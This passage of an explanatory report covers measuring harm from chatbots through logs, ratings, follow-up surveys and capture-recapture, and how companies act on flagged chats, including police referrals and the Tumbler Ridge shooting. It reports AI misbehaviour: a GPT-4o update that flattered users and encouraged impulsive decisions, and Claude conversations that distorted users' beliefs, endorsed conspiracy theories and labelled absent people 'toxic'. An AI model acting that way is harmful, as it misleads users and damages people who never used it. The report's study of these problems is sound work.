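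Software companies have the same problem with A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of a product by giving them to different users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who have a 50 per cent chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors. Doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

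Wang and colleagues' mathematics also works for logs. Someone who uses a chatbot once every 30 days on average has a 21 per cent chance of appearing in a one-week log and a 61 per cent chance of appearing in a four-week one. But the mathematics assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people come back. Wang and colleagues say this is true of most software experiments. It isn't true when a failure drives people away, and collecting logs for longer won't make up for those people's absence.

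### Who rates

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons attract people with strong feelings. If 90 per cent of replies are satisfactory, and users rate 1 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest, only 47 per cent of the ratings will be positive.

At the technology company Cisco, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated this problem in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. They took a public set of AI replies with quality scores from GPT-4 and had simulated users rate some of them, with the chance of a rating depending on the reply's topic and quality. The average rating was 25 to 43 percentage points away from the true figure. They chose the simulated users' habits, so the result shows how large the error could be, not how large it is on a real service. They also mention a real system that scored 34 per cent on users' ratings and 83 per cent after correction, but these figures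 come from their earlier publication, and the corrected one is an estimate.

Ratings can also make a service look safer than it is if people enjoy the harmful replies. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and elsewhere, searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs or lead them to hand moral judgements or important personal decisions over to Claude. They found severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

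The team also examined conversations that users had sent feedback on. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, so an analyst who looked for harm only among the thumbs-down ratings would miss many of them. Such conversations also became more common in the feedback data, particularly after May 2025. The researchers can't tell whether Claude's behaviour changed or different people started sending feedback.

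In April 2025, OpenAI released a harmful update partly because users liked it. The update made GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited the flattery. Its early assessment was that the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users can prefer replies that agree with them.

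Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It chose to follow the users' reactions and finished the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and the next day OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

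Ratings had influenced both the training and the A/B test, so the test was poorly suited to catching problems the training had caused. Adding more users to the same test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. But in the two days after the release, OpenAI monitored early use, user feedback and its internal signals, and together these showed that something was wrong.

### Who reports harm

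Drug regulators have relied on reports of side effects for decades, and researchers have compared those reports with intensive monitoring of patients to measure how many side effects go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies, found that a median of 94 per cent went unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still 85 per cent.

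Even doctors who see an obvious, life-threatening drug reaction often don't report it. Over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin come away. Only 4 per cent of these cases reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*.

A regulator could follow the trend in harm from reports only if the unreported share stayed constant. According to *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a German study of 20,854 reports, reporting also depends on how severe the reaction is, how new the drug is, who reports it and how much media attention it gets. In the worked example, if a news story persuaded 15 per cent of the remaining harmed users to complain instead of 5 per cent, reports would triple from 500 to 1,500 even if no more people were harmed.

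The general lesson from medicine, that a serious harm can produce very few reports, is safer to apply to AI than the figure of 94 per cent, which isn't an estimate for AI. A thumbs-down takes less effort than a report to a drug regulator, so more people may use it. But a chatbot user usually has to recognise the harm alone, while a patient often has a doctor who knows what side effects to expect.

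Many people who are worse off after using a chatbot may not know it. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude and then regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Other users had come to believe conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these users still held those beliefs, so they had no reason to complain. The researchers could identify harm that had already happened only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation, so they missed anyone who realised it later.

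### Harm to people who never used the assistant

In some of those conversations, Claude told users that somebody in their life was "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and sometimes what to do about the relationship. The person being described wasn't there to respond. If a user leaves her husband on that advice, he may never learn that an AI system was involved. He can't check the transcript or rate the response, and she may be delighted with the advice. She may also be right about him, but an analyst would have only her side of the story.

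Job applicants wrongly rejected by a screening system may not know that software made the decision, and someone who loses money to a scammer can't see that a chatbot wrote the messages. The Philadelphia police likewise couldn't see that a false tip came from Claude.

People who don't know that an AI system was involved in harming them can't complain about it, so collecting more complaints won't find them. They are also missing from any rate that divides harms by the number of users. An analyst could search users' chats for descriptions of people who may have come to harm, but that would mean studying people who never agreed to be in the log.

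## Correcting for missing users and missing reports

The chatbot in the earlier example harmed 2 per cent of its 1,000,000 users, but an analyst who studies only the 892,000 who stayed finds a rate of 1.12 per cent. The several ways to correct this figure all need an assumption or new information, because the records of users who stayed are compatible with many different rates of harm among those who left. For now, suppose the analyst can tell which of the remaining users the chatbot harmed.

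### Weighting the users who stayed

*Inverse-probability weighting* weights each remaining user by 1 divided by that user's chance of staying. Harmed users had a 50 per cent chance of staying, so each counts as two people. The others had a 90 per cent chance, so each counts as 1.11 people. The 10,000 harmed users who stayed represent 20,000 people and the 882,000 others represent 980,000, which gives a harm rate of 2 per cent.

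The analyst can make this correction only if she knows the chance of staying for both harmed and unharmed users. Normally she knows only that 89.2 per cent of all users stayed. If she uses that figure for everyone, each remaining user counts as 1.12 people and the rate is still 1.12 per cent. To work out the chance for harmed users separately, she would need to know how many of them left, which is the number she is looking for.

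Analysts usually estimate each user's chance of staying from facts they have about everyone, such as country or length of membership. *Post-stratification* is a simple way to do this. The analyst divides users into groups, measures the rate among those who stayed in each group, and averages those rates, weighting each by the group's size before anyone left.

Suppose a chatbot has 200,000 new users and 800,000 established users, and it harms 5 per cent of the new users and 1.25 per cent of the established ones. If 40 per cent of new users and 4 per cent of established users leave, and harmed and unharmed users in each group are equally likely to leave, the rate of harm among those who stay is 1.76 per cent. Post-stratification corrects this to the true rate of 2 per cent, because the users who stay in each group are typical of that group.

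It fails when harm itself drives people away. In each group in the table, half of the harmed users and a tenth of the others leave, as in the original example.

| Group | All users | Stayers | Harmed stayers | Rate among stayers | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 200,000 | 176,000 | 5,000 | 2.84% | 5% |
| Established | 800,000 | 716,000 | 5,000 | 0.70% | 1.25% |

Averaging the two rates by group size gives 1.13 per cent, hardly better than the uncorrected 1.12 per cent. The rate is too low within each group, so reweighting the groups can't correct it.

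Both methods normally assume that data are *missing at random*. Despite the name, this means that whether users leave can depend on things the analyst has recorded, such as whether they are new, but harmed users can't be more likely to leave than otherwise similar users. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (2026) proves that, under some further technical assumptions, weighting gives the right answer whenever other methods that assume missing at random do. But Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the assumption is rarely credible for data from passive observation, which would include chat logs.

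Two American surveys show how badly weighting can fail. In 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey collected about 250,000 responses a week on Covid vaccination, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse about 75,000. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), the surveys overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively. Household Pulse was wrong even though it weighted its answers by education and race, presumably because vaccinated people were more likely to answer than unvaccinated people of the same education and race.

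*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from the Delphi-Facebook side, argues that the critics' measure of bias doesn't show whether a survey can track trends. This is a fair point that also applies to logs. If the number of harmed users doubled to 40,000 and half of them still left, the rate among stayers would also double, from 1.12 to 2.26 per cent. But if the harms also became more serious and three quarters of the harmed users left, the rate among stayers would be 1.14 per cent, and the analyst would see almost no change.

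*Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) shows that analysts can sometimes find the right weights even when harm drives people away, by using an *instrumental variable*. Here, that would be something that affects how often the chatbot harms people but has no other effect on whether they stay. For example, the company could randomly give half of its users an older model that harms 3 per cent of people, and the other half a newer one that harms 1 per cent.

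| Model | Users at the start | Harmed stayers | Other stayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 500,000 | 2,500 | 445,500 |
| Older | 500,000 | 7,500 | 436,500 |

Only one pair of weights, 2 for harmed users and 1.11 for the others, brings both rows back to 500,000. These weights are correct, and the analyst found them without contacting anyone who left. But the result is fragile. If the older model were also slower, and this drove away one more user in every 100, the same calculation would give a harm rate of 3.1 per cent.

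### The range without any assumptions

The analyst can also calculate a range without assuming anything about the people who left. If the chatbot harmed none of those 108,000 people, the total is the 10,000 harmed users who stayed. If it harmed all of them, the total is 118,000. The true rate must therefore be between 1.0 and 11.8 per cent.

The gap between these *worst-case bounds* always equals the share of people missing, which here is 10.8 percentage points. Studying more users won't narrow the gap if the same share leaves. The bounds can be wrong if the analyst miscounts the users who left or misjudges which of the remaining users were harmed.

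Many researchers find such ranges too wide to use. Manski recalls that the statistician William Cochran helped propose a similar worst-case analysis in 1954 but later found its results too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers should accept that they can't conclude as much as they would like. That is sound advice here because even a wide range can settle a decision. If the company has promised to withdraw a feature that harms more than 0.5 per cent of users, it already knows enough to act.

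If the promise were to act at 3 per cent, the analyst would need a narrower range. She could get one of 1.12 to 2.2 per cent by assuming that leavers were harmed at least as often as stayers, but no more than ten times as often. The lower limit is plausible if harm makes people leave, but she would need evidence for the upper limit of ten times.

She could also compare groups. Suppose the range is 1.0 to 11.8 per cent in one country and 1.5 to 4 per cent in another, where fewer users left. If she has good reason to think the true rate is the same in both countries, she can narrow the first range to 1.5 to 4 per cent.

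Asking people why they are leaving also helps to narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), which studies HIV in Malawi, narrows its bounds by separating people whose data are missing for reasons related to the outcome from those whose data are missing for other reasons. Suppose 60,000 of the chatbot's leavers had lost access because their employer cancelled a subscription. If the analyst assumes that they came to harm as often as stayers, only the other 48,000 remain uncertain, and the range narrows to between 1.1 and 5.9 per cent. That assumption would fail if the employer had cancelled because the chatbot was harming its staff.

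### Following up the people who left

The most direct remedy is to choose some leavers at random and find out what happened to them. Suppose the analyst contacts 1,000, all of them answer, and 93 describe a harm. She can combine this rate of 9.3 per cent with the rate among stayers:

(0.892 × 1.12%) + (0.108 × 9.3%) = 2.0%

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1.8 to 2.2 per cent, allowing for chance in which leavers she picked. She removed nearly all the uncertainty by randomly sampling fewer than 1 per cent of the leavers.

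HIV clinics in Africa have used this method on a large scale, because patients who stop coming may have died. Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues (2018), in *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment*, studied 165,464 patients in Zambia, of whom 28,111 had dropped out of contact. Health workers looked for 2,892 of the missing patients and learned whether 2,163 of them were alive. Adding these results raised the estimated share of patients who died within two years from 1.9 to 7.0 per cent.

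Adding the newly found cases to the old total still misses cases among the people nobody traced. *Sampling-Based Approaches to Improve Estimation of Mortality among Patient Dropouts* reports that in a Kenyan programme, known deaths within a year came to 1.7 per cent of patients. Adding the deaths that outreach workers discovered raised this to 2.8 per cent. But the workers had looked for only 1,143 of 3,624 dropouts and found out what had happened to 621. When the researchers used these 621 to represent the other dropouts as well, the estimate was 9.2 per cent. In the chatbot example, each leaver who answers likewise represents 108 people.

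People who don't answer bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. If 60 per cent of unharmed leavers answer but only 30 per cent of harmed ones do, the analyst gets 572 answers from her 1,000 leavers. Of these, 28, or 4.9 per cent, report harm, and the overall estimate falls to 1.5 per cent. If the two response rates are reversed, the overall estimate rises to 2.8 per cent.

The medical studies suggest that the people who are hardest to reach may be the worst affected. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, a study of HIV treatment, tried to trace 68 patients who had dropped out. It found that 40 had died, but 22 remained missing. Those 22 had started treatment with much lower counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, than the patients who were still alive and in care.

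How researchers look for people who left also affects what they find. *Correcting mortality estimates among children and youth on antiretroviral therapy* found a higher death rate among missing patients traced by health workers than among patients still in care, but a lower rate among those found through linked health records. The two methods were used in different countries, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, people who appear in another clinic's records have often just changed clinics. A chatbot company that studied only former users who later opened a new account would probably also underestimate harm.

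If a company can't contact users who have left, it might use a rate from another service. *Correcting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* does this for HIV clinics, using 15 earlier tracing studies. It found that the more patients a clinic loses, the lower the death rate among those lost. The figure of 9.3 per cent would therefore probably be too high for a chatbot that loses half its users, since many of them may have left out of boredom.

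A death is easier to verify than most harms from chatbots. Follow-up can't reveal a harm that the user still doesn't recognise, such as a false belief that the chatbot encouraged.

### Asking users who haven't complained

So far the analyst has known which stayers were harmed, but in practice only 500 of the 10,000 complained. She can instead ask randomly chosen users whether a recent reply caused them a problem. If she asks 5,000 of the stayers and everyone answers accurately, she should expect about 56 (1.12 per cent) to report harm.

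The timing of the question should also be random, regardless of how the conversation ended. A question at the end of Dana's chat would have missed the false confirmation, because she still thought her flight had changed. Asking a few days later would have caught it. If the analyst samples everyone who used the chatbot that month, the same questions can also serve as a follow-up with people who have since left.

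A survey can invite people at random and still get unrepresentative answers. Delphi-Facebook invited a random sample of Facebook's active users, and its estimate was still off by 17 percentage points. This suggests that a company should put more effort into getting replies from a few hundred people than into sending a million pop-ups.

### Estimating cases that nobody recorded

*Capture-recapture* uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

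Suppose users reported 500 harms, an AI judge detected 800, and 40 cases are on both lists. The judge found 40 of the 500 reported cases, or 8 per cent. If it also found 8 per cent of all cases, its 800 detections imply a total of 10,000:

500 × 800 ÷ 40 = 10,000

The two lists contain 1,260 different cases, so about 8,740 of the estimated 10,000 are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because the lists overlap so little, and the 95 per cent interval for the total is about 7,000 to 12,500. The total also covers only harmed users who stayed, so the analyst still has to correct for those who left.

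*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists four conditions for this calculation, all of which are doubtful for chat logs. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, analysts must be able to match cases correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and nobody may enter or leave the population during the period the lists cover.

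The first condition, independence, is the most important. If the same cases tend to appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimate too small. For example, *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that doctors are more likely to report severe cases. In chat logs, an angry user may both complain and write something in the chat that alerts the judge. If this raised the overlap from 40 to 100, the estimate would be only 4,000.

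The lists can also share fewer cases than they would by chance. Users may mostly report harms that happened after the chat, while the judge finds only those visible in the text. With an overlap of 20, the estimate would be 20,000. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier warnings that analysts can't directly test whether the lists are independent or whether every case has an equal chance of appearing on a list. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a third helps analysts check whether the other two depend on each other.

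False flags and missed matches also inflate the estimate. If the judge had raised another 800 false flags, the calculation would give 500 × 1,600 ÷ 40, or 20,000. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) shows algebraically that when half of one list is wrong and the other list is complete and correct, the estimate doubles. The analyst should therefore have people check the judge's flags first. If she then fails to match 10 of the 40 shared cases, perhaps because those users complained by phone, the estimate rises from 10,000 to about 13,300.

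A second AI judge would be easier to use than user reports, but similar judges tend to share their mistakes, as in two-stage review. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured this for programs that detect AI-written text. Two detectors' false alarms on human-written pages were almost independent, but their misses on pages written with AI were correlated, at 0.27 in one test set and 0.18 in another. The study left out a third detector, from the same developer as one of the others, because its errors were not independent either.

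*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested capture-recapture on AI agents' logs in an experiment where the true number of actions was known. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions while shutting down and restarting the programs that carried log records, to create real gaps. On average, 6.8 per cent of actions were missing from every source. When Theodoro combined the two ordinary logs with the final state of the data that the agents had changed, the 95 per cent interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. With the two logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 runs, because the same outages had removed records from both.

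In other tests with simulated losses, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The share of intervals containing the true count fell to 19 per cent, but the intervals hardly got wider, so an analyst looking only at the result would have had no warning. She has to check beforehand what could make both sources miss the same case. Choosing sources of different kinds helps. For example, the travel agency could compare customers' complaints with the airline's booking records.

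### Correcting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Missing ratings are harder to correct for than a missing group of users, because people's decision to rate depends on the quality the analyst wants to measure. Suppose 5 per cent of a chatbot's replies get a thumbs-up and 10 per cent get a thumbs-down. Half of all replies could be satisfactory, with users rating 10 per cent of the good ones and 20 per cent of the bad ones. The same figures would also result if 80 per cent were satisfactory and users rated about 6 per cent of the good ones and 50 per cent of the bad ones.

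Morandi and Viswanathan tested ways to correct for this in the May 2026 simulation described earlier. They sorted 20,000 replies by topic and dropped the half, approximately, that fitted no topic well. GPT-4 had rated 62.5 per cent of the rest as good, and they treated that share as the true value. Dissatisfied simulated users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to give a rating.

| Method | Estimated share of good replies | Error in percentage points |
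|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected ratings | 26.2% | 36 |
| Weighting by how often users rate each topic | 37.9% | 25 |
| Four models with weak prior information | 30.0% to 84.7% | 22 to 33 |
| One model with outside knowledge of rating habits | 54.8% | 8 |

A *prior* is an assumption built into a statistical model before fitting it to data. The four models with weak priors included very little information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings, so their results couldn't distinguish a good chatbot rated mostly by unhappy users from a bad one. The successful model's priors were that users rate about 7 per cent of good replies and are about 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones, with a wide margin around both figures.

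The uncorrected error depends on how much satisfied and dissatisfied users differ in their likelihood of rating. It was 2.5 points when both groups were equally likely to rate and 43 points when the difference was largest, so the range of 25 to 43 points given earlier, from the study's abstract, is too narrow. The gap of 40 to 50 points in the real system, mentioned earlier, comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025).

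The simulation probably overstates how well the correction works. The simulated users rated between 2 and 12 per cent of good replies, depending on the topic, and the successful model assumed 7 per cent, exactly the middle of that range. When dissatisfied users were no more likely to rate than satisfied ones, the correction increased the error from 2.5 to 12.5 points. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true answer in all 50 repeated trials, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

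Morandi and Viswanathan say that companies can set the priors from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts they already have. As the example with 5 and 10 per cent shows, this also requires guessing what share of replies are good. They suggest assuming that half are good and relying on the wide margins to cover the error.

A company that has kept its transcripts can avoid most of this by having people judge a random sample of replies, whether or not users rated them. With 500 replies, the result would usually be within about 4 percentage points of the true share. The correction is more useful when reviewers can't judge a reply without knowing what happened to the user afterwards.

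### The privacy cost of each remedy

Most of these methods require more personal data than the original log contains. The ICO (2023), the British data-protection regulator, tells organisations not to assume that more data can replace better data. It also warns that using sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, to test for fairness may require additional safeguards.

| Method | Extra personal data | Less intrusive version |
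|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | None, if the company knows how many people left | None needed |
| Post-stratification | Traits such as age or ethnicity, for stayers and for the whole user base | Use facts the company already has, such as length of membership |
| Follow-up of leavers | Contact details and an account of the harm | An optional question when people close their account |
| Random questions | Answers about recent experiences | Store answers without account names |
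| Capture-recapture | A link between each complaint and a conversation | Match by a random conversation number, then delete the link |
| Correcting ratings | The topic of each conversation | Use only totals for each topic |

If harm drives people away, collecting demographics from everyone is hard to justify, because the company would gain sensitive data and still get the wrong answer. Following up with people who left is more intrusive for each person, but it affects far fewer people and addresses the problem directly.

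The Zambian health workers phoned patients, searched for them in their communities and asked families about deaths. A chatbot company shouldn't go nearly that far. Someone may have told the chatbot about a violent partner who reads their email, so a message to former users shouldn't mention what they discussed or suggest that the company thinks they came to harm. If people have asked the company to delete their data, it shouldn't keep their addresses for a survey. Those people will be missing from the follow-up, and the analyst has to count them as unknown.

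It makes sense to calculate the bounds first and contact people only if their answers could change a decision. If so, a well-run sample of 1,000 leavers is usually enough, and contacting all 108,000 would add little.

### What a published figure should state

A reader can't judge a harm rate without knowing who is missing from it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly reported failures of AI agents, is unusually clear that its counts depend on who publishes and can't show how common failures are. It also notes that one entry may cover a single victim or a large malware campaign.

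*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates the amount of harm from exposure, the number of people who could have been harmed. This helps show whether a system has become more dangerous or just more popular. The framework also grades estimates by the quality of their evidence, and gives no estimate if experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

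For the chatbot, a company that got 572 answers from 1,000 leavers could publish the following.

| Fact to state | Example |
|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Users who came to harm at least once in March |
| Whom it covers | 1,000,000 consumer accounts, without business customers or temporary chats |
| Who is missing | 108,000 users who left, and the number who opted out of analysis |
| How analysts found cases | The judge's version and instructions, its measured error rates, and how many flags people checked |
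| Uncorrected rate | 1.12% of users who stayed |
| Response to follow-up | 1,000 leavers chosen at random, 572 answers, 28 reports of harm |
| Corrected rate | 1.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 1.7% |
| Main assumption | Leavers who didn't answer came to harm as often as those who did |
| Range without that assumption | 1.3 to 5.9%, before allowing for chance in the sample |
| Harms the method can't detect | Harm that users don't recognise, and harm to people who never used the chatbot |

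In this example, the corrected rate and its interval are both below the true rate of 2 per cent because, among users who left, those who had been harmed were less likely to answer. Only the wider range includes the true rate, so a company that published the corrected rate alone would mislead its readers.

The company should also explain any data it discarded and show how much the result depends on that choice. Theodoro excluded 23 of 300 planned runs because of technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the experiment went to sleep or ran low on battery. The paper reports a success rate of 97 per cent without those runs and 90 per cent with all of them counted as failures. The first result met the study's target, but the second was too uncertain to show that the target was met.

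## Acting on what a log shows about a person

Companies use logs to measure harm rates across groups of users, and also to decide whether to warn a particular user, close an account or call the police. An error of one percentage point in a published harm rate may change nothing, but a mistake about one person can send police to the wrong home.

### From a flag to the police

Suppose a crime writer asks ChatGPT how long a poisoned man would stay conscious, and a filter flags the chat. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains what can happen next.

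1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, pick out the chat.
2. A trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of the rules or escalate the case.
3. If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts.
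4. If there are signs of serious harm outside the chat, investigators assess the risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The user need not have mentioned a target, a weapon and a date.

The writer's case should end at the second step, though by then a stranger has read the chat.

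The police referral rule covers only harm to others. When a user seems likely to harm themselves, ChatGPT suggests crisis services. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but it doesn't show them the conversation.

Anthropic has published less about when it reports conversations to police. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that the company reported two Claude conversations to police within six weeks, one of them over an alleged threat to its chief executive, and that it has published no threshold for doing so. Brinsa is a consultant writing on his own website, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from Anthropic. Before complying with a government request, OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

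| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read a flagged chat | Trained reviewers, with limited access on secure systems | Designated safety staff |
| Possible action on the account | Warning, restriction or ban | Warning, suspension or ban |
| When it contacts police unasked | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | No published threshold, according to Brinsa |
| When it answers a government request | Valid legal process or an emergency | As the law allows, including emergency requests |
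| How to appeal | By email or through customer support | Banned users can ask for a review |

US law requires a company that finds child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, but there is no similar general duty to report threats of violence. Most child-safety reports also take less interpretation. Of the 15,079 that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A classifier for new images produced another 2,018, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These categories leave 254 reports unexplained.

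A violent sentence has no fingerprint to match. Somebody has to decide whether the user means it.

### What 11.4 million bans can't show

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It doesn't break the total down by reason, and its grounds for a ban range from serious misuse to using Claude in a country where the company doesn't offer it. The total counts accounts, not people, so one spammer with 10,000 accounts adds as much to it as 10,000 customers with one account each. Anthropic also doesn't state how many accounts it had in total, or how many of the bans a person reviewed beforehand.

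Users filed 398,000 appeals in those six months, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. That is 10.6 per cent of the appeals and about 0.4 per cent of the bans, but neither figure is an error rate. Mistakes are probably rarer among unchallenged bans, because people running automated spam accounts have little reason to appeal. But some people who were banned by mistake will have opened an account with another company instead of appealing. If only 1 per cent of the 11 million unchallenged bans were wrong, that would be another 110,000 mistakes, more than twice the number Anthropic corrected. The company could estimate the true rate by having fresh reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans.

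OpenAI's figures on police referrals are even less detailed. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say which countries were involved or how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, citing two news stories. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including referral counts by country or the number of bans.

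The most useful addition would be the number of referrals in which police found evidence of a threat beyond the chat itself. Without that number, readers can't tell whether 200 referrals prevented attacks or sent police to people who were writing fiction.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Police say that on 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. Ten days later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

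O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They closed the account but did not refer it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) also reports that staff considered a referral. The decision not to refer the account was therefore deliberate, since people reviewed the case and applied the rule they had.

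Despite the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) says the company contacted it after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

How OpenAI reached its decision is now the subject of lawsuits. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports claims that the company's global affairs team blocked recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on 21 September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* describes a similar allegation in that suit, and *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* (Owen, 2026) quotes the province's claim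 that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

The public can't assess either side's case without the attacker's messages. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give her government the chat history. If the messages described a school and a gun, the reviewers made a terrible error. If they were violent but vague, the reviewers' decision looks much more defensible, and a rule that caught the attacker would also have caught many people who never hurt anyone.

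OpenAI changed its rules anyway. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible and would report the same account if it found it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of returning users. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) confirms these changes.

According to the letter, OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. If OpenAI had finished the new criteria by then and rechecked the accounts it had already banned, it might have reported this one in time. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister later asked for a similar review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year. A company that lowers its threshold should routinely review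 past cases against the new one.

Legislation has moved more slowly. British Columbia's premier called for federal rules on when AI companies must contact the police, according to The Logic. In June, the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The province welcomed the bill but said it had wanted more. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill may affect. A legal duty to report users would make that issue harder to avoid, because companies would then be searching private chats partly for the state.

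### How readily companies should call the police

The duty to warn comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist in California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The state's supreme court ruled in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient threatens. The case supports a duty to act, but it also shows that calling the police may not prevent the harm.

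Like the psychologist, a chatbot company may know about a plan that nobody else has heard. This is the best argument for a low threshold for reporting to the police. If officers visit someone harmless, they waste an afternoon, but if the company doesn't report a killer, several people may die. Closing the account is a poor substitute for reporting, because the company can then no longer monitor someone it has just judged to be dangerous.

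A referral worked well in a Florida case. OpenAI told the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm his ex-girlfriend. Local police identified her and found that he had been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that he had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, while his lawyer said he owned no guns. What he told ChatGPT about the weapons may therefore have been false, and police had to look beyond the log to establish that he had been messaging the woman.

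A low threshold for reporting users to the police would mostly add reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone, because attackers are so rare. A police visit can end badly for someone in a mental-health crisis, or lead to them losing a job or custody of a child. Futurism also raises the possibility of swatting, in which someone impersonates an enemy and types violent threats into ChatGPT so that armed officers raid the enemy's home.

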